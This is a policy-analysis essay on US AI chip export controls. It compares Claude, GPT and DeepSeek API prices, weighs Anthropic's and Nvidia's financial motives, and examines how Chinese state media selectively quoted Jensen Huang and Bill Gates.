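Claude costs two to three times as much only in comparison with GPT-5.2, an older model. The ratio was right in March, when Morph's *Claude API vs ChatGPT API Pricing (March 2026)* (2026) put GPT-5.2 at 2.9 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 for reading and 1.8 times cheaper for writing. By late May OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.5, which the investor Tunguz listed on 20 May at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million written, against $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. Anthropic's main model was therefore slightly cheaper than OpenAI's ten days before the article appeared.

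The comparison with DeepSeek is stronger. Claude cost dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's small model and about 14 times as much as its large one. But the price per token is not a reliable measure of what a finished job costs, because a weaker model fails more often and has to try again. In April, Morph's *Cheapest LLM APIs in 2026* (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V3.2 was about 30 times cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4.6 per token but only 12 times cheaper per completed coding task. PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the price per token "says almost nothing about what a task costs".

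Morph sells access to DeepSeek's models, so it has its own reason to make DeepSeek look cheap. But the prices it cites are correct and come from the developers' official pages, where anyone can check them. The mistakes came from using an old comparison and misdescribing what it measured.

Anthropic has since done roughly what the newspaper recommended. In November its small model, Haiku 5.5, cost $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.50 per million written for shorter prompts, less than DeepSeek charged for V4.1 Flash even at off-peak times. If fear of cheap competitors is the main reason for Anthropic's views on China, those views should soften as the price gap closes, but it is too early to tell whether they will.

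### What engineers and investors said about Amodei in 2025

People in the Chinese AI industry had questioned Amodei's motives since his essay on DeepSeek in January 2025. Geopolitechs, which covers Chinese technology policy, collected reactions from WeChat groups of engineers, product managers and investors. Many thought the essay was not entirely wrong, but that it was small-minded and left out inconvenient facts. One wrote, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter."

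An engineer in these groups noted that Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang were also asking for restrictions on Chinese AI. He concluded that the subject had become politics and "picking sides" rather than technology, and that the idealistic pursuit of AI was over. The three men's agreement could reflect a shared business interest, but it could also reflect a shared belief about China, since they compete with each other and agree on little else.

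Other members of the groups discussed the substance. One, an intellectual property lawyer, doubted that distilling a model without copying its weights or code would count as substantial copying under copyright law. The widely shared rebuttal that export controls can no longer decide the race came from the same circles.

The most detailed account of Amodei's supposed motives is GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, written soon after Amodei's own essay. It reports that many Chinese practitioners, who had admired Anthropic, said publicly that they had lost basic respect for the company and Amodei. They had read his earlier essay about using AI to end disease and poverty, and objected that he now wanted a "unipolar" world.

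The essay then argues that DeepSeek had put Anthropic in an "existential crisis". At the time, Anthropic charged more than any other developer for its models and had not yet released a reasoning model like DeepSeek's R1, which was also cheap. R1 also relied much less on training with human ratings, a technique Amodei had helped invent. According to the essay, Anthropic would face awkward questions about method and cost when it released its next model, which gave Amodei a reason to play down R1 in advance.

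This is a plausible explanation for the tone of Amodei's essay, but less so for his policy. The Chinese essay concedes that he had called for tighter chip controls before. He already held that position when DeepSeek was little known, so it cannot have begun as a response to R1, although R1 may have made him press it harder.

The essay also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself, because he suspected DeepSeek of having smuggled chips yet denied that the controls had failed. This is an argument about the controls, and he answers that they matter mainly for much larger purchases. He may be wrong, but his company's finances are not evidence either way.

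### What a motive can show

A person's claim is weaker evidence when they have a financial interest in it. Suppose a reader thinks chip denial is as likely to work as not, and a disinterested expert has an 80% chance of saying it works if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. If she says it works, the reader's confidence should rise from 50% to 80%.

Now suppose a company profits from the controls. There is a 90% chance it would say they work if they do, and an 80% chance it would say so if they don't. Hearing the company say so raises the reader's confidence only from 50% to about 53%, or 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8). The company's interest removes nearly all the value of its testimony, but the reader's confidence doesn't fall below 50%, as it would if a bad motive were evidence that the claim was false.

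The reader then has to check the claim against other evidence. For example, Anthropic had a strong motive to choose a low figure for Huawei's 2026 output, but Epoch AI's later estimate agreed with it. Anthropic's statement that better methods cannot make up for missing chips is less well supported, because Chinese models have stayed close to American ones.

A speaker's motive matters most when the claim is a promise. Readers can check Huawei's chip numbers without trusting Amodei, but the third premise depends on what companies such as Anthropic do with a lead, so it matters whether Anthropic wants safety or market share. Its dropped pledge to pause and its six-week training delay are much better evidence of this than its job advertisements, because they show what it did when caution meant giving something up.

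### The same test for Nvidia and Chinese companies

Nvidia, which opposes the controls, has at least as large an interest in them as Anthropic, which supports them. On 21 May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taiwan that "all in all, the export control was a failure". He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years (Axios, 2025). Two weeks earlier he had said that losing that market would be a "tremendous loss" (Lim, 2025).

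Anthropic has a financial interest in its claim that the export controls work, as Nvidia does in its claim that they fail. That doesn't make either claim false, so both have to be judged on evidence. Huang's main figure, Nvidia's falling market share in China, is weak evidence that the controls have failed. It measures what Nvidia lost to its competitors, not how much computing power China has, which could be far below what it would have had with unrestricted imports.

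Chinese state media have treated Nvidia's and Anthropic's commercial motives differently. In November 2023 *Global Times* defended Nvidia's efforts to design chips it could still sell in China under American rules. Its commentary, quoted in *Taipei Times* (2023), described Nvidia as doing "legitimate business" in the face of "strong political interference in free trade". *Science and Technology Daily*, however, treated Anthropic's wish for foreign customers as a reason to dismiss what the company said.

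A Chinese editor could point to a moral difference between Nvidia, which wants permission to sell its own goods, and Anthropic, which wants the government to stop other companies from buying. People who care about free trade may well find Anthropic's position worse. But this difference has no bearing on which company describes the effect of the controls more accurately.

Chinese companies also have differing interests. Huawei gains when Nvidia is absent from China, while AI developers want to buy Nvidia's chips. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests are more persuasive, such as Ren Zhengfei's admission that Huawei's chips were a generation behind.

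### Jensen Huang in China Daily

Huang's remark was useful to Chinese newspapers because he is American and runs the company that the controls were designed around. Selecting, repeating and placing foreign statements to support a position can be called amplification. It brings a statement more readers but adds no evidence for it, unlike independent agreement, where two people reach the same conclusion from their own evidence.

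China Daily reported Jensen Huang's remark the same day in Ma (2025), *US gov AI chip export controls fail, says Nvidia chief*, which quotes the word "failure" accurately and gives the fall in Nvidia's market share. The choice of quotation was ordinary journalism, since Western outlets picked out the same word. Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, put it in a *Fortune* headline, and the German broadcaster DW led with it.

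Ma doesn't mention what Huang wanted. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Trying to ‘Best Serve’ Chinese Market Despite US Export Controls* (2025), Huang asked the American government to let Nvidia and other chip companies sell more freely to China, and said this would help the American economy. DW also reports his warning that customers who cannot get American chips will take the "second best" option.

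The omitted remarks show that Huang thought it a failure that Chinese companies were learning to do without American chips, a development that Chinese officials and state newspapers present as a success. The policy he proposed would keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia, a dependence that Beijing has spent years trying to end. Ma's report says that an important American opposes the controls, but not that he opposes them partly because they help China become self-reliant.

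The last paragraph of Ma's report says that the controls have forced Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and spend heavily on their own supply chain. Because it follows several statements by Huang, readers could easily attribute it to him. The Standard's *Nvidia says US export controls on AI chips to China* includes nearly the same sentence as the reporter's own background. Attributing the claim to Huang would not misrepresent his view much, since Axios reports that he also thought the controls had fuelled Chinese industry.

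*US chip restrictions backfiring* (Otorbaev, 2025), a guest column in *China Daily* by a former prime minister of Kyrgyzstan, repeated the remark six weeks later. Otorbaev concedes that the United States still has a significant lead in AI chips. He introduces Huang as somebody who normally avoids politics so as not to upset the administration. This makes the criticism sound reluctant, although a chief executive who has lost half of a large market has an obvious reason to speak up. Where the column relies on Huang, it adds nothing to what he said, though it may look like a second foreign criticism of the controls.

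### One Bill Gates interview, five uses

In May 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told CNN that American restrictions had pushed China to go "full speed ahead" in making chips. Chinese state media used the interview at least five times in about five weeks, and their accounts of it differ.

*Bill Gates* (2025), a short item from the state broadcaster CGTN, says that the bans are backfiring and reports Gates's view that open software ensures that neither the United States nor China will dominate AI. China Daily's editorial *US should cease measures aimed at curbing China's high-tech progress* instead reports him as saying that open-source software makes it hard for Washington to curb China's development. Only CGTN's version mentions a limit on China as well as on the United States.

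The difference matters for the buy-time argument. If open software prevents anyone from dominating, Gates disagrees with Amodei about whether a lasting lead is possible, but also with anyone in Beijing who hopes China will have one. The editorial uses only the disagreement with Amodei, which helps its case against Washington.

*Global Times* first quotes Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, who accuses the United States of using "hegemony" to interfere with markets and says that the restrictions have driven China to innovate. It then quotes Gates's "full speed ahead" from the interview. This order makes Gates appear to support Li's opinion of American hegemony, whether or not he shares it.

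On 21 May China Daily quoted Gates as saying "We made clear to them that they needed to make their own chips", and used the quote to argue that tripping up others only makes them run faster. In mid-June a commentary from CGTN (2025) returned to his point that neither country will "permanently dominate" technology. State media therefore did not always cut the part of his view that also applies to China, since CGTN reported it twice.

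In this case, one man said once, in a television interview, that the controls had backfired. He was giving an opinion, not reporting a study, but a regular reader of these outlets might think that American experts keep saying it. Gates had held a similar opinion for some time. In *Despite chip curbs, nation will progress*, published in *China Daily*, Cheng (2023) reported that Gates had told a *Financial Times* podcast the United States would never succeed in keeping cutting-edge chips from China. Cheng cited him right after writing that several multinational companies opposed the sanctions, although Gates no longer ran a multinational company by then.

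### Critics who need no quotation

Many Western critics of the controls work on the subject professionally and argue from American interests. In the Asia Society essay *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Triolo argues that controls meant for a narrow set of critical technologies have spread to large parts of the chip industry. Castro (2026) addresses American policymakers in similar terms in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*.

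Triolo is a partner at a consultancy, where he leads its technology policy work, and Castro heads a think tank that receives corporate funding. The publishers disclose these ties beside the articles. As with Anthropic, the ties are a reason to check the arguments.

Triolo's and Castro's arguments would be no less true if *China Daily* quoted them. If Chinese approval made an argument less true, Beijing could discredit any American critic by praising him. Critics cannot control who quotes them, and an editor who wants to embarrass Washington will prefer well-argued criticism.

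The claim that Jensen Huang shares with Chinese newspapers can be answered on its merits, whether or not they cite him. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that reducing dependence on foreign chip suppliers was official Chinese policy before April 2018, when Washington restricted sales of American chips to the telecommunications company ZTE.

### Who in China calls the controls futile

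Anthropic says that the main voices in China calling the controls futile "seem to be CCP officials and state media", and that they are "likely angling to influence US policymakers". It hedges both claims and gives little direct evidence for either in its paper.

Its evidence is that executives at Chinese AI companies complain of the shortage. But a person can think that the controls hurt now and will eventually fail, as the engineer who answered Amodei did. Beijing may likewise be sincere when it calls the controls useless and demands that Washington lift them, because a policy can do a lot of damage without achieving its purpose.

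The word "futile" is also too broad. CSIS, writing about a Huawei phone chip, distinguishes the claim that the controls have not achieved all their aims from the claim that they are strategically useless. Most Chinese critics say something closer to the first, or that the controls will fail eventually. Xiang Ligang, the head of a telecom industry association, told China Daily after an earlier Huawei advance that American curbs would fail "in the long term" and might backfire. The buy-time argument already allows for the controls failing in the long term.

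Xiang and the engineer are not officials. The scholars Han and Liu (2024) argue in *Backfire controls* that restrictions on technology are hurting the United States. So there are voices outside the government, but Xiang, Han and Liu all appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper. Whether they count for or against Anthropic depends on whether one goes by the speaker or the publisher. An editor can make an official position look widely held by selecting scholars who are sympathetic to it.

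A fair test of Anthropic's claim about who calls the controls useless would use a large sample of Chinese writing on them, including trade magazines and WeChat posts as well as newspapers. Researchers would record each speaker, where they spoke, and whether they called the controls harmful, counterproductive or useless. Anthropic would be right if "useless" came mostly from officials and from journalists writing in their own name. Researchers could not settle this from English-language sources, because the Chinese state pays to publish in English and most Chinese engineers do not write in it.

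Judging the motive requires different evidence. If state outlets stressed in English that the controls are futile but in Chinese that chips are scarce, or called the controls futile most often just before trade talks, that would suggest a campaign aimed at Washington. Such a campaign could clearly work, since in June 2025 the American government made some export controls part of a trade deal with China. Geoffrey Gertz, a former official at the US National Security Council, said this had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" and that China would keep pushing (Rogelberg 2025). Much of the coverage described here also appeared in English, so American officials can read it.

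Other explanations also fit. Analysts quoted in South China Morning Post's *Why is China fighting so hard against the US’ new chip ban* saw Beijing's protests in May 2025 as a sign of growing confidence that it could outlast Washington. State media also write for readers at home, who may need reassurance, and for companies, which the government wants to buy Chinese chips. Beijing later delayed H200 imports, which would be odd if its newspapers were only trying to get American chips, though the government might still have wanted the machines to make its own chips.

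Anthropic also cites foreign sources when they suit it. Its paper discounts Chinese state media on chips but cites an article in a "state-owned media outlet" as evidence that Chinese laboratories depend on distilling American models. This can be defended, because a state outlet that admits a Chinese weakness is speaking against its interest and deserves more belief than one that boasts. But that defence requires judging each statement by what the speaker stood to gain from it. By that standard, an official's claim that the controls are futile deserves little weight on his word alone and still has to be checked against the number of chips.
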